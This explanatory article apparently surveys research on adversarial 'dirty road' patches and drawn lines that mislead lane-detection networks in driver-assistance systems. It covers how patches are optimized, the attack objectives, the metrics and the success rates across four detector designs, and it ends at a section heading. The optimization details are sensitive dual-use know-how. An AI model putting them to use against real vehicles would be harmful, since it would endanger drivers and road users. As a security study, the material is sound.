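# How vulnerable different lane detector designs are to adversarial patches on the road surface

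## Lane detection, lane centering and patches on the road

A lane detector is a neural network that takes an image from a car's front camera and reports where the lane lines are. Its main use in cars today is lane centering, a driver-assistance feature that steers the car to keep it in the middle of its lane while the driver supervises. *Clearing the Confusion* (2022), AAA and Consumer Reports' list of plain names for driver-assistance features, lists lane centering as steering support. A car that combines it with adaptive cruise control reaches Level 2 on the engineering body SAE's scale of driving automation, which means the driver must watch constantly and remains responsible for the driving.

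Because the steering follows the detected lines, anything that shifts those lines can move the car off course. Security researchers have shown that a printed patch on the road surface can do this. Lane detectors come in several different designs, and it is hard to establish whether any of them resists such a patch better than the others, partly because the usual way of scoring a lane detector does not measure where the car ends up.

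### From a camera frame to the steering wheel

In *Dirty Road Can Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020) introduced the dirty road patch, a grey printed patch with a stain-like pattern computed to mislead a lane detector. They tried it on openpilot, comma.ai's open-source driver-assistance system, and their description of how openpilot worked at the time is a good guide to lane centering in general.

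The camera supplies 20 frames a second. Software first crops each frame to the road surface and its lines, which leaves a much smaller image (openpilot's model took 512 by 256 pixels as input). The lane detector typically uses this crop to produce points along each lane line, and a fitting step then draws a smooth curve through them.

The next stage, the planner, cannot easily compute a centreline from an undivided mass of lane-line pixels, as *Monocular Lane Detection Based on Deep Learning* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2024) explains. The planner needs each line separately, either as an ordered set of points or as the equation of a curve. The system then takes the midpoint between the left and right lines of the ego lane (the lane the car is driving in) at each distance ahead, and these midpoints form the desired path.

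A steering controller converts that path into a steering angle. Openpilot used model predictive control, which predicts how the car would move from its current speed and steering angle, then picks the steering that best follows the path.

Before this decision reaches the wheels, the system limits how fast the steering can change. The version of openpilot that Sato and colleagues tested sent steering commands 100 times a second, and each could change the steering angle by at most 0.25°. Makers impose such limits because of what the steering hardware can physically do and to keep the car stable and safe.

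This chain fits the systems in the attack studies better than it fits openpilot today. According to the release notes for *openpilot 0.11*, comma.ai has since 2021 shipped driving models that learn the whole task at once and do not refer to lane lines. It has also stopped using model predictive control for steering on the road, according to the notes for *openpilot 0.10*. Other manufacturers publish much less about their designs. In 2022, Sato and Chen's *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models* still described the separate stages as the industry's standard solution.

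### Why one fooled frame barely moves the car

Suppose a patch completely fools the detector in a single frame, and the controller commands the steering to turn by 90°. The next frame arrives 50 milliseconds later. In that time the car carries out five steering commands, which turn the steering by at most 1.25° in total. Sato and colleagues calculate that at 45 mph the car moves sideways by no more than about 0.3 mm before the next frame.

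A rough calculation supports this. At 45 mph a car covers about one metre in 50 milliseconds. With a steering ratio of 16 to 1 and a wheelbase of 2.7 m, both ordinary for a family car, turning the steering wheel by 1.25° turns the front wheels by less than a tenth of a degree. Over one metre of road, that moves the car a quarter of a millimetre off its path.

A sustained error accumulates because each command adds to the angle the steering has already reached. If the steering turns at a constant rate, the car's heading changes with the square of the time and its sideways position with the cube. With the same typical values and no tyre slip, one second (20 frames) of steering at the maximum permitted rate moves the car roughly 0.7 m sideways.

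comma.ai's current *Safety* documentation gives a similar figure. Under its limits, which follow international standards, the car takes 0.9 seconds at maximum actuation to deviate 1 m sideways. The company says it wants the car never to change course too quickly for the driver to react safely. But Sato and colleagues put the average driver's reaction time to a road hazard at 2.5 seconds, which is much longer than 0.9 seconds. Some drivers will be quicker, especially with their hands on the wheel. The limits protect well against a single bad frame, but much less against a patch that keeps working for a second.

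The attacker's main difficulty is keeping the patch effective, because the car's response changes the camera's view. If the patch bends the detected lane to the right, the car steers right, and the following frames show more of the road on that side. The patch now appears elsewhere in the image and at another angle. If the pattern worked only from the centre of the lane, the detector would recover once the car began to drift, and the controller would steer back.

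Sato and colleagues dealt with this by simulating the drift while they computed the patch. They compared this method with a more common one, which prepares a patch for many possible views without working out which ones the steering will produce. Simulating the drift raised the success rate by more than 50%, which is fair evidence that the loop between steering and camera matters.

Sato and colleagues argue that, without its limit on steering changes, Openpilot could have made a very large turn at once if a patch thoroughly fooled its model in a single frame. The model carried 512 numbers forward from each frame to the next, and the controller started each calculation from its previous solution, but in their view neither would have been enough to prevent such a turn.

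### Adversarial examples and what the attacker knows

An adversarial example is an input constructed to make a model go wrong. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), defines the term for classifiers as a sample that an attacker has changed, often only slightly, so that the model assigns it to a class the attacker has picked. An attacker targeting a lane detector instead aims to bend the detected line or push it sideways.

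A patch is an adversarial example confined to one region of the scene, which the attacker may change quite visibly. Because it is a physical object, it must still work after printing, in changing light and as the camera gets closer with every frame. NIST calls such attacks physically realizable, and its examples include printed eyeglass frames that mislead face recognition and black and white stickers that mislead a road sign classifier. The drawn-line attack is related to the road patch but cruder. The attacker searches for the line position and width that mislead the detector most, then adds that line to the road.

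The strength of an attack depends a good deal on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model and its weights and can compute gradients. The gradients show which way the detected line would move if each point on the patch became slightly lighter or darker. The attacker makes many small changes that move the line in the desired direction, recomputes the gradients and repeats, often thousands of times.

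The steering controller is hard to include in this calculation because it generally has no usable gradient with respect to the camera image. Attacks on lane centering therefore target the detected lines, which the controller then follows.

In a black-box attack, the attacker can only query the model by submitting images and infer from differences in the outputs what to change. A transfer attack needs even less contact with the target, because the attacker computes it on one model and uses it against another, in the hope that both make similar mistakes.

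Sato and colleagues defend the assumption of white-box access on the grounds that an attacker can buy or rent the same car and reverse-engineer it, and that openpilot's code is public. A better reason to compare designs using white-box attacks is that they come closest to the worst case. If a black-box attack fails, the detector may be robust, or the search may have been poor. NIST notes that stronger attacks have repeatedly broken published defences that had been tested against weak ones.

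It is even harder to judge a detector's robustness from transfer results, where the attack was prepared on a different model. In the research that NIST reviews, the success of such attacks depends on both the target's vulnerability and the complexity of the model used to prepare them. A detector that resists a patch made for another model may still have no defence against one made specifically for it.

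### Five kinds of output

Sato and Chen (2021), in *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks*, sort lane detectors into four groups by how they represent a lane line and pick one model from each. They count Openpilot's driving model among the curve-fitting designs, but it is worth treating separately because it also predicts where to drive.

- SCNN labels every pixel of the image as belonging to a lane line or to the background.
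- UltraFast divides the image into rows of cells and picks, for each lane line, one cell per row.
- LaneATT starts from a large set of straight candidate lines and corrects the promising ones with sideways offsets.
- PolyLaneNet outputs the coefficients of a polynomial, so that each lane line is a smooth curve from the start.
- Openpilot's model, in the versions that researchers attacked, outputs the left and right lane lines together with a driving path.

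These choices limit the lane shapes a detector can report. A low-degree polynomial cannot zigzag, while a set of pixel labels can take almost any shape. Such limits could plausibly make a detector more or less vulnerable to a patch, and only tests can show which.

### Accuracy and F1 on the TuSimple dataset

Most of those tests use scoring from the 2017 TuSimple Lane Detection Challenge. According to He and colleagues, its dataset contains 6,408 highway images in stable lighting, 2,782 of them reserved for testing. Each image is 1280 by 720 pixels. The annotations give the horizontal position of each lane line at heights spaced 10 pixels apart.

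Image-level accuracy is the share of these sampled points that the detector gets right, where "right" means within 20 pixels of the annotated line, measured horizontally. For a single line,

accuracy = (sampled heights with an error under 20 pixels) / (all sampled heights).

The F1 score counts whole lines. A detected line is a true positive if its accuracy against an annotated line is at least 85%. Precision is the share of detected lines that are true positives, recall is the share of annotated lines that the detector found, and F1 combines the two:

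F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

In an invented example, an image has two annotated lines, each sampled at 40 heights, and a detector outputs three lines. Its left line is close enough to the annotation at 36 heights (90%), its right line at 30 (75%), and its third line matches nothing on the road. Accuracy is 66 points out of 80, or 82.5%, and the third line does not lower it. For F1, only the left line counts as found, so precision is 1/3, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.4.

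If the right line improves at four more heights, it reaches 34 out of 40, exactly 85%, and becomes a true positive. Accuracy rises slightly to 87.5%, while F1 doubles to 0.8. A patch can cause an equally large drop, so a collapse in F1 may reflect only a modest shift in the detected lines.

Sato and Chen find no justification for the 20-pixel or 85% thresholds, and they point out that the scoring leaves out several things that matter for driving.

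The accuracy score doesn't reflect which line the detector missed, because it gives the left line of the ego lane the same weight as the left line of the neighbouring lane. Missing the neighbouring lane's line doesn't affect lane centering. A detector that misses the ego lane's left line but still finds the neighbouring lane's can get the same score, but the system may then mistake the neighbouring lane's line for the ego lane's, compute a midpoint too far to the left and steer there.

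The scoring also weights all points equally, although points near the car should count for more in steering than points far away. Perspective makes this worse. Twenty pixels correspond to 10 cm of road where a 3.6 m wide lane spans 720 pixels of the image, but to 1 m higher up in the image, where the same lane spans only 72 pixels.

The shape of the error also matters. Sato and Chen observe that a car can stay centred even when the detected lines are more than 20 pixels out, as long as they run parallel to the real ones. If both lines shifted to the same side, the midpoint would shift too, but the car would settle at a fixed offset, whereas a line that bends away keeps pulling the steering with it. The 20-pixel rule can therefore mark a harmless parallel shift as wrong at every height while accepting most of a line that bends dangerously away.

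In attacked images that Sato and Chen show, SCNN gets higher accuracy than PolyLaneNet, even though SCNN's lines curve heavily and PolyLaneNet's stay roughly parallel to the road markings. To find out which of the two would keep a car in its lane, they let each detector's output steer a simulated car and measured how many metres it strayed.

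## How the same attacks were run against four detectors

Before Takami Sato and Qi Alfred Chen compared the four detectors, each published attack on lane centering had targeted a single system. In *WIP*, a 2022 workshop paper, they point out that Sato and colleagues had tested the dirty road patch only on openpilot. Pengfei Jing and colleagues had tested their road stickers only on a Tesla Model S, whose detector labels pixels. Anyone asking which kind of detector was weaker had to rely on results from two different attacks on two different systems.

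Sato and Chen kept the attacks and the steering the same and changed the detector. For pixel labelling they chose SCNN, a winning model from the TuSimple challenge. For each of the other three designs they took the most accurate model whose official code was public, which gave them UltraFast, LaneATT and PolyLaneNet. For the main tests they did no training themselves and used weights already available online, all trained on TuSimple images. All four networks process each frame independently.

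The comparison used Openpilot's steering controller, but Openpilot's own driving model was not one of the four detectors. Results for that model come from separate experiments.

### Computing the patch

Because the car drifts as the patch takes effect, the attacker needs camera frames that nobody has recorded. Sato and colleagues make them out of recordings of a human driving normally down the lane:

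1. Software flattens a recorded frame into a bird's-eye view of the road and pastes the patch onto it, always at the same spot on the ground.
2. A motion model works out where the latest steering command would have taken the car. It treats the car as a bicycle with one front and one rear wheel, so it needs little more than the wheelbase.
3. The software shifts and rotates the bird's-eye view by the difference between that position and the recorded one.
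4. It turns the result back into a driver's view, crops it and passes it to the lane detector. The detected lines produce the next steering command, and the cycle starts again with the next frame.

Shifting the view leaves gaps and distortion at the edges of the image, but the crop removes most of them. The method also treats everything in view as flat on the road, which works better on an open road than in heavy traffic. The recordings in these studies show free-flowing traffic, with at least five to nine seconds of clear road ahead of the car.

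Once the attacker has a full set of frames, they compute how the patch should change in each one to mislead the detector more. These changes will not all match, since a pattern that works well from 7 m may do little from 3 m. Sato and colleagues map the changes back onto the flat patch and average them, giving more weight to frames in which the patch fills more of the image. They adjust the patch, simulate the drive again and repeat. During this process they add small random errors to the car's position and heading, and some blur to the patch, so that the pattern doesn't depend on the car following one exact path.

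The patch also has to pass for a repaired and rather dirty piece of road, which limits what the attacker may change. The pattern starts from an asphalt-like base colour and can only make it lighter, in shades of grey. If B is the brightness of the base and Δ the amount added at a given point, then

Δ ≥ 0 and B + Δ < brightness of the lane lines.

A penalty on the total added brightness makes the pattern even fainter. In the comparison, the attacker could alter only half of the patch's pixels.

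Where the patch covers a lane line, the software redraws the line unchanged on top of it. Sato and colleagues note that the attack would be easier without this rule. The rule also matters for the comparison, because a patch that hid the lines would mostly test how a detector copes with missing markings. With the lines redrawn, they remain visible in every frame, and the attack has to mislead the detector with the pattern around them.

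Sato and Chen attacked each detector with the same limits and the same 200 rounds of adjustment. They took these settings from the earlier work on openpilot, where the settings had given the best balance between effect and disguise. Using the same settings makes the comparison even-handed in one sense, but settings that suit openpilot may suit some of the four detectors better than others. A low success rate against one detector could partly reflect the fact that the attack wasn't tuned for it.

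### One objective for four output formats

The attacker also needs an objective, which is a number to raise or lower. In the original attack, this was the slope of the desired driving path, added up over many points ahead of the car and over all the frames. But Sato and colleagues wrote that objective for openpilot's model, which outputs lines as seen from above, while the four detectors in the comparison output them in the driver's view. The objective that Jing and colleagues used for their stickers was also unsuitable, because it works only on detectors that label pixels.

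Sato and Chen defined a single attack objective for all four detectors, the "expected road center", so that differences in results would not come from different objectives. It is the average horizontal position of all the detected lane lines, weighted by the probability the detector assigns to each. When the car is in the middle of the road, this average should be near the middle of the image, or 0.5 if the image is one unit wide. The attacker raises the number to send the car right and lowers it to send the car left. When an attack spans several frames, the objective is the mean over those frames.

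The formula depends on what the detector outputs. SCNN and UltraFast both produce a map of probabilities for each lane line, so for them

expected road center = (1 / (L × H)) × Σ i × P(l, i, j),

where the sum runs over every lane line l, every horizontal position i and every row j. P is the probability that line l passes through that point, L is the number of maps and H is the number of rows.

PolyLaneNet outputs four coefficients for each line, which define a cubic curve. Its formula reads the curve's horizontal position at a fixed set of heights and averages over them:

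expected road center = (1 / (L × H)) × Σ (a j³ + b j² + c j + d).

The sum is over lines and sampled heights j, H is the number of sampled heights, and a to d are each line's coefficients.

LaneATT outputs a probability π for each of its candidate lines, together with a sideways offset at each height. The objective takes the candidate's average position after correction and weights it by the probability:

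expected road center = Σ π × (average over heights of candidate position + offset),

summed over all candidates.

The three formulas share an idea, but they don't attack each detector in quite the same way. The LaneATT formula, as Sato and Chen print it, never divides by the total probability. Suppose two candidates sit at 0.3 and 0.7 of the image width, each with a probability of 0.5. The sum is 0.15 + 0.35 = 0.5, which is their correct average position. If a patch cuts both probabilities to 0.1, the sum falls to 0.1, so the lines appear to have moved far to the left when the patch has only made the detector less sure that there are any lines.

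The same can happen with SCNN, which assigns a probability to every pixel, so the probabilities in a row don't have to add up to a fixed total. UltraFast chooses among the cells of a row, which limits this effect. The PolyLaneNet formula contains no probabilities, so an attacker has to move the curve.

The objective has a second weakness for all four detectors, because it measures the average position of the lines, while the original objective measured how sharply the path bends. Shifting both lines sideways by a constant amount therefore scores the same as a bend that moves them by the same average distance, though the bend affects steering more. The objective also counts the lines of neighbouring lanes, which lane centering does not use.

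None of this affects the measure of success in the driving tests, which is where the car goes. But it means that the attacks in the comparison are probably not the strongest possible, and that how far they fall short may differ between detectors.

### Attacks without access to the weights

Sato and Chen also ran two black-box attacks. The first keeps the dirty road patch, with the same limits on colour and brightness, but estimates the gradients from queries using natural evolution strategies (NES). NES adds random noise to the current patch many times and measures how each noisy version changes the expected road center. It then averages the noise, giving positive weight to noise that moved the center in the desired direction and negative weight to noise that moved it the other way, and uses this average as the gradient.

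This search takes a lot of computation, because the attacker tried 100 noisy samples in each of 200 rounds, or about 20,000 patches per case. It is also imprecise, because a patch has so many pixels that 100 random samples give only a little information about each. Sato and Chen suspect that the limits on the pattern make the problem too complicated for this kind of estimate. When they doubled the rounds for PolyLaneNet to see if more time would help, targeted success rose from 25% to 27.5%, or one more case out of 40. More rounds of the same search would evidently not have helped much, though a better search might have.

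The second black-box attack is the drawn-line attack, adapted from Jing and colleagues. The attacker adds one straight white line to the road, within the area that the patch would have covered. The line's five parameters are two coordinates for each end and a width between 1.2 and 12 cm (an ordinary lane marking is about 10 cm wide). The attack tries 200 lines in all, using a tree-structured Parzen estimator, a search method that generates new lines similar to earlier ones that worked well.

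Jing and colleagues didn't know how the Tesla used its lane detections, so they searched for small marks that would make it detect a large false lane. Sato and Chen used the expected road center as the search objective instead, and also let the search choose the line's angle.

The drawn-line attack involves choosing only five numbers, so 200 attempts cover the possibilities much better than they would for a patch. The line also looks like the lane markings the detector has learned to find, and it doesn't have to stay darker than the real ones. The attack is cruder and uses no gradients, but it isn't necessarily weaker than the patch attack.

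### The image test: 60 cases

The first test measures how much an attack lowers the usual TuSimple scores. Each TuSimple clip lasts one second and has 20 frames, and only the last is annotated. Sato and Chen picked 30 test clips at random and attacked each twice, once to the left and once to the right. They placed a patch 3.6 m wide and 36 m long on the road, starting 7 m ahead of the car.

They then computed accuracy and F1 with the TuSimple thresholds, but only for the two lines of the ego lane. This addresses one of their complaints about the benchmark, that it gives neighbouring lanes the same weight as the ego lane. The scores without an attack will therefore not match the ones the detectors' developers published, which include the other lines.

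No car moves in this test, so the other limits of the TuSimple scoring remain.

### The highway test: 40 scenarios

The second test, which appears in both the 2021 preprint and the 2022 workshop paper, lets each detector steer. It uses 20 highway recordings from comma2k19, a public dataset of more than 33 hours of driving between San Jose and San Francisco in a 2017 Toyota RAV4. Attacking each recording to the left and to the right gives 40 scenarios. The patch again starts 7 m ahead and is 36 m long, but it is now 5.4 m wide, so it extends beyond a standard 3.6 m lane and needs lane lines redrawn on it.

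The four detectors were trained on images from a different camera, so Sato and Chen trimmed the comma2k19 images until the sky and the ground took up the same proportions as in TuSimple and the lane filled 78% of the width (*Supplementary Materials*). Trimming corrects the geometry but not the light or contrast, and the TuSimple images are generally brighter, with more distinct lines.

The controller from openpilot 0.7.0 needs lane lines as seen from above, so Sato and Chen projected the detected lines into that view, using a conversion they set by hand for each scenario from the road markings. The controller then steered along the midpoint of the left and right lines, within the usual limit on steering changes. The car's speed came from the recording, as did its steering angle in the first frame.

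An attack succeeds if it moves the car more than 0.735 m sideways within 2.5 seconds. The distance comes from Sato and colleagues, who took a standard US highway lane of 3.6 m and the width of the RAV4 including its mirrors, which works out at 2.13 m. A car in the exact centre of the lane then has

(3.6 − 2.13) / 2 = 0.735 m

to spare on each side. At that distance the mirror is level with the lane line and the tyres are still a little way inside it.

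Sato and Chen measure the deviation from the path the same detector would have steered without the attack, because the human drivers did not always keep to the centre and this comparison isolates the attack's effect. But a deviation of 0.735 m then no longer always means the car reaches the lane line. If the unattacked car would have been 0.3 m left of centre, an attack that moves it 0.735 m to the right counts as a success, even though it leaves the car 0.435 m right of centre, well inside the lane.

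The time limit is based on a California handbook for commercial drivers, which allows 1.75 seconds to perceive a hazard and another 0.75 to 1 second to act. Sato and colleagues used the lower total, 2.5 seconds. British guidelines and the US National Safety Council use 3 seconds, so the shorter limit makes the test slightly harder for the attacker. All these figures are for braking. Sato and colleagues apply them to steering, reasoning that a driver has to notice a problem before taking over from automated steering, much as they would before braking in an ordinary car.

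The attacker computed each patch using only the first 20 frames (one second) of the drive, but the test ran for 50 frames (2.5 seconds). At 65 mph, the car reaches the patch after about 0.25 seconds and has passed it completely after about 1.5 seconds. If the detector recovers, the car has roughly a second of unpatched road to steer back, but this only helps if the car has not already crossed the threshold.

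Sato and Chen report targeted success, where the car goes in the direction the attacker wanted, and untargeted success, where either direction counts. They also report the benign failure rate, which is the share of unattacked runs in which the simulated car strays more than 0.735 m from the human driver's path, and which should be zero. They attribute these failures partly to inaccuracies in the motion model and to human drivers who wandered within the lane, but both affect all four detectors equally, so they cannot explain why one fails more often than another.

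Finally, they replayed every attack against the three detectors it was not made for, to measure transfer.

With only 40 scenarios, each one changes the success rate by 2.5 percentage points. If the scenarios were independent, a success rate near 50% would have a margin of error of about 15 points either way at 95% confidence. They are not fully independent, because each stretch of road appears twice. A 30-point gap between detectors therefore deserves attention, but a five-point gap is too small to interpret.

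### The one-second test: 100 scenarios

For their paper at CVPR 2022, a computer vision conference, Sato and Chen wanted to compare the TuSimple scores with actual driving on the same images. No dataset had both lane annotations and the driving data they needed, so they made one, Comma2k19-LD. It has 100 one-second clips, chosen at random from comma2k19 recordings at more than 30 mph. They marked the left and right lane lines by hand in all 2,000 frames.

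They attacked 50 clips to the left and the other 50 to the right. This time they used only the white-box patch, at the narrower width of 3.6 m, with the controller from openpilot 0.6.6.

The test has no threshold for success. It scores each run by its end-to-end lateral deviation, or E2E-LD, the largest distance between the car and the lane centre during the run:

E2E-LD = max |L(t) − C(t)| for all times t up to T.

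L(t) is the car's sideways position, C(t) is the lane centre at that point on the road, and T is one second. Sato and Chen chose one second because the original patch attack took about that long on average to succeed against openpilot.

Because E2E-LD is measured in metres, it distinguishes between attacks that the highway test would simply count as failures, such as one that moves the car 0.7 m and one that moves it 0.1 m. But E2E-LD values should not be read against the 0.735 m threshold, because the run is much shorter than in the highway test. E2E-LD is also measured from the lane centre, so a car that starts off-centre has a score before the attack has any effect.

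Speed also limits how large the score can get. One second of steering at the maximum permitted rate moves a typical car about 0.3 m at 30 mph, 0.7 m at 45 mph and 1.4 m at 65 mph. A thoroughly fooled detector in a slow clip can therefore score lower than a mildly fooled one in a fast clip. All four detectors were tested on the same clips at the same speeds, so their averages are still comparable.

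E2E-LD is slow to compute, because each frame depends on how the car steered in the frames before it. Sato and Chen wanted something cheap enough to monitor while training a detector, and proposed the per-frame simulated lateral deviation, or PSLD. It uses the detected lines from a single frame to steer the car for one step. After that, the simulated car follows the true lane centre, with no further images and no further detection. The score is

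PSLD = (1 / T) × max |L(t) − C(t)| for t from 1 to T,

where L(t) is now the position in this simplified drive and T is a number of frames. The idea is to see how far one frame's mistake carries before correct steering cancels it. Sato and Chen tried every T from 1 to 20 and reported their main results for 10. Their "true" centre is itself an approximation, a smoothed version of the path the human driver took.

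| | Image test | Highway test | One-second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 60, from 30 TuSimple clips | 40, from 20 comma2k19 recordings | 100 comma2k19 clips |
| Attacks | White-box patch, black-box patch, drawn line | White-box patch, black-box patch, drawn line | White-box patch |
| Patch size | 3.6 × 36 m | 5.4 × 36 m | 3.6 × 36 m |
| Does the detector steer? | No | Yes, for 2.5 seconds | Yes, for 1 second |
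| Measure | Accuracy and F1 | Share of cases over 0.735 m | Largest distance from lane centre (E2E-LD) |

### Simulated frames and no printed patches

Every attacked image in these three tests was made on a computer. Sato and Chen did not print a patch or paint a line for the comparison, and none of the four detectors steered a real car. Sato and colleagues had earlier printed a patch and a road at 1:12 scale and filmed them with openpilot's camera device, but they tested only openpilot's model that way.

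Printing, changing light and the camera's exposure might weaken the attack on one detector more than the attack on another, for instance if one patch relied on faint texture and the other on a few bold streaks. The simulation tests all four detectors under the same conditions, which is enough to compare them in principle but not to estimate how likely a patch is to work on a real road.

### A toy disturbance

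The next four sections each explain one of these detectors, using an invented example to show how its output format handles bad evidence. In the example, a lane line that is straight in the image is sampled at ten evenly spaced rows, with row 1 nearest the car. Something on the road shifts the visual evidence for the line 60 pixels to the right in rows 1 to 3 and leaves rows 4 to 10 unchanged. Close to the car, 60 pixels is roughly 30 cm of road.

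This example shows only which lane shapes each output format allows. It can't predict how any of the four detectors behaves under a patch, because a trained network uses the whole image, and the displaced evidence may change its output too much or not at all.

At one extreme, a format that reproduced the evidence row by row would report a line with a 60-pixel jog. Seven of its ten points would be right, for an accuracy of 70%, and the line would count as missed in the F1 score because it falls short of 85%. At the other extreme, a format that could only slide the whole line sideways would shift it by 18 pixels at every row, because the average displacement is the best least-squares fit. All ten points would then lie within the 20-pixel tolerance, and accuracy would be 100%.

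The expected road center is the same for these two lines because both have moved 18 pixels on average. The steering controller responds to them differently, however, because one line has a kink just ahead of the car and the other is straight.

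## SCNN: labelling every pixel

Semantic segmentation means sorting every pixel of an image into a class, such as road, car or sky. Lane detectors that use it estimate, for each pixel, the probability that a lane line passes through it. Sato and Chen note that the top three entries in the 2017 TuSimple challenge all worked this way, and later detectors such as RESA do too. This approach needs more computation than the others because the network classifies every pixel, even though most are background. It also needs a further step to turn the labelled pixels into lines.

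SCNN (Spatial CNN) won the challenge with an accuracy of 96.53%. *Spatial As Deep* (Pan, Shi and colleagues, 2017) introduced it to fix a weakness of ordinary convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which process an image by combining information from small neighbourhoods of pixels. Lane lines are long and thin, and traffic or wear often hides parts of them. An ordinary CNN tends to detect such a line in broken pieces, whereas a person would infer the hidden parts from the visible ones.

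To train the network to do the same, Pan and colleagues collected 133,235 frames in Beijing and marked the lane lines even where cars hid them or the paint had worn away. Sato and Chen attacked an SCNN trained instead on TuSimple's highway images, which show light traffic and clear markings. That network therefore probably had less training in inferring hidden or worn lines.

### Passing messages between rows and columns

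SCNN takes an image of 800 by 288 pixels. Its early layers reduce this to a grid of 100 by 36 cells, each covering 8 by 8 pixels and described by 128 numbers.

SCNN then works down the grid one row at a time. It runs the top row through a small convolution and adds the result to the second row. The updated second row goes through the same convolution, which changes the third row, and so on to the bottom. In simplified notation,

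new row j = old row j + f(K ∗ new row j−1),

where K is a set of learned weights that stays the same for every row, ∗ stands for convolution along the row, and f replaces negative values with zero. Pan and colleagues settled on a convolution nine cells wide. Evidence can therefore move up to four cells sideways with each row, which lets it follow a slanting line. The network repeats the process from bottom to top, and then across the columns in both directions.

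Each row passes on what it has already received, so a clearly visible stretch of line can influence the detection at the other end of the image. Pan and colleagues tested this by letting all the rows pass their messages at once, before any had been updated, so that evidence moved only one row. On their own dataset, F1 fell from 71.6 to 65.2, compared with 63.2 for no message passing. They counted a line as found if it overlapped the annotated one by more than half, with both drawn 30 pixels wide.

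The gains were largest on roads in shadow, where F1 rose from 54.7 to 66.9, and on roads with painted arrows, where it rose from 74.0 to 84.1. These results are mildly encouraging because shadows and arrows are distractions on the road surface, as a patch would be, but unlike a patch they aren't designed to mislead the network. Because messages travel in every direction, clean road beyond a patch could help correct the detection inside it, or the patch could spread its error to the clean road.

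### From probability maps to lines

SCNN produces a probability map for each of the four lane lines it can report. A small extra network estimates the probability that each line exists. If that estimate is above 0.5, the software picks the position with the highest probability in every 20th row of the line's map and joins these points with cubic splines.

This step doesn't check whether each point is consistent with the next. A cubic spline is smooth, but it passes through every point it is given, so it rounds off a kink without removing it.

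In the toy disturbance, if the probabilities follow the evidence exactly, the three nearest points move 60 pixels to the right and the other seven don't move. The spline reproduces this jump and overshoots by about 6 pixels on each side of it.

The line counts as missed for F1, but the jog might hardly affect the car. If the lane's other line is unaffected, the midpoint moves half as far as the disturbed line, or about 15 cm near the car. Further ahead the path returns to the true centre, so the controller would steer the car briefly to the right and then back. A 36 m patch is much harder to recover from, because it disturbs far more than three rows in ten and keeps doing so as the car drives over it.

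Picking the highest probability also means that a small change in the probabilities can move the output a long way. Suppose that in one row the real line has a probability of 0.50 and a false mark 60 pixels away has 0.40, so the software reports the real line. If a patch changes these values to 0.44 and 0.46, the reported point jumps 60 pixels to the false mark.

This creates a mismatch with the attack that Sato and Chen used. Their objective, the expected road center, counts the probability of every pixel, but the steering depends only on the peaks. An attacker can raise the objective by adding faint probability across one side of the image without moving any peak. Some of the optimization in the attacks on SCNN may well have produced changes like this, which don't affect the steering.

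### Results under attack

Sato and Chen took their SCNN weights from a public PyTorch version rather than from Pan and colleagues' own code. The first two columns of the table show results from the image test, and the last two show results from the highway test.

| | Accuracy | F1 | Targeted success | Untargeted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 89% | 75% | – | – |
| White-box patch | 58% | 28% | 78% | 98% |
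| Black-box patch | 86% | 69% | 43% | 75% |
| Drawn line | 72% | 37% | 58% | 70% |

SCNN had the highest accuracy of the four detectors under the white-box patch, at 58%. But on the highway, the same kind of attack moved the car past the threshold in 39 of 40 cases, 31 of them in the intended direction, and no detector did worse.

SCNN also had the highest benign failure rate, at 30%, or roughly six of the 20 highway recordings. Its steering on these unfamiliar images was unreliable even without a patch, which makes the attack results harder to interpret.

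The clearest example is the black-box patch, which took only three points off SCNN's accuracy in the image test but pushed the car past the threshold in 30 of 40 highway cases. In 13 of those, the car went only in the direction opposite to the one the attacker intended. Black-box patches computed on the other three detectors worked about as well. When Sato and Chen replayed them, SCNN's untargeted rate stayed between 73% and 80%.

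SCNN's errors seem to reflect a general difficulty with unusual things on the road more than a particular weakness that the patch exploits. Testing a plain grey patch with no computed pattern would have helped to distinguish these explanations, but the comparison didn't include one.

In the one-second test, the white-box patch raised SCNN's average E2E-LD from 0.21 m to 0.48 m, the second-smallest value of the four detectors under attack. LaneATT reached 0.72 m, although it had the same white-box success rates as SCNN on the highway. The success rates could not show this difference because nearly every highway case was over the threshold. This suggests that SCNN drifts more slowly, though its patch was also narrower.

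### Why the drawn line worked less well

The drawn line produced the targeted result against SCNN in 23 of 40 cases, compared with 33 for UltraFast. The difference is probably too large to be chance, and Sato and Chen offer two explanations for why SCNN did better.

The researchers observe that SCNN's lines under attack are not smoothly curved and stay parallel to the real lane in most sections. They think this shape helps keep the car on course. This fits the toy example, where an error near the car does not change the rest of the line. Pixel labelling makes this possible because it does not force lines to be smooth.

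But UltraFast also reports a separate position for each row, so its output format allows the same kind of jog, yet the drawn line misled it far more often. This freedom also helps an attacker who can compute the pattern in detail, because the detector will report almost any shape the patch can produce. For example, SCNN reported heavily curved lines under the white-box patch in the image test.

The other explanation, which Sato and Chen suggest in their workshop paper, is that UltraFast may rely too much on local features, while SCNN may use more of the scene, including how lane lines run roughly parallel. SCNN's message passing makes this plausible. A single false line covers little of the road, so the surrounding evidence could outweigh it. A 36 m patch with a computed pattern leaves SCNN much less clean road to use, which would explain why it held up so poorly against the white-box version.

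The results for the black-box patch do not fit this explanation well. Counting both directions, the patch threw SCNN off course in 30 cases and UltraFast in only 19. If using more of the scene protected SCNN from bad evidence in general, it should have helped here too.

Sato and Chen have also suggested the opposite, that SCNN depends less on global information, because it seems to detect the same spot on the road consistently from frame to frame. They inferred this consistency from the unattacked runs of the one-second test, where SCNN's single-frame errors had a correlation of 0.93 with its deviation over the whole run, compared with 0.38 to 0.54 for the other detectors. Neither suggestion has been tested directly.

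A fairly simple way to test whether the message passing helps would be to attack both SCNN and Pan and colleagues' baseline, which is nearly the same network without it. Comparing SCNN with UltraFast can't settle the question, because the two also use different networks for the first stage of image processing. Pan and colleagues built SCNN on VGG16, while the UltraFast in the comparison used ResNet18.

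Part of the gap may come from a poor search. When Sato and Chen tested SCNN with the lines they had found for UltraFast, the car strayed in 83% of cases, compared with 70% for the lines they had searched for on SCNN itself. The search therefore missed more damaging lines, perhaps because of the mismatch between the expected road center and the peaks that determine SCNN's output. UltraFast's own figure was 93%, so using the 83% figure for SCNN shrinks the gap in untargeted success from 23 points to 10, which is too small to support a conclusion from 40 cases.

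### The Tesla sticker study

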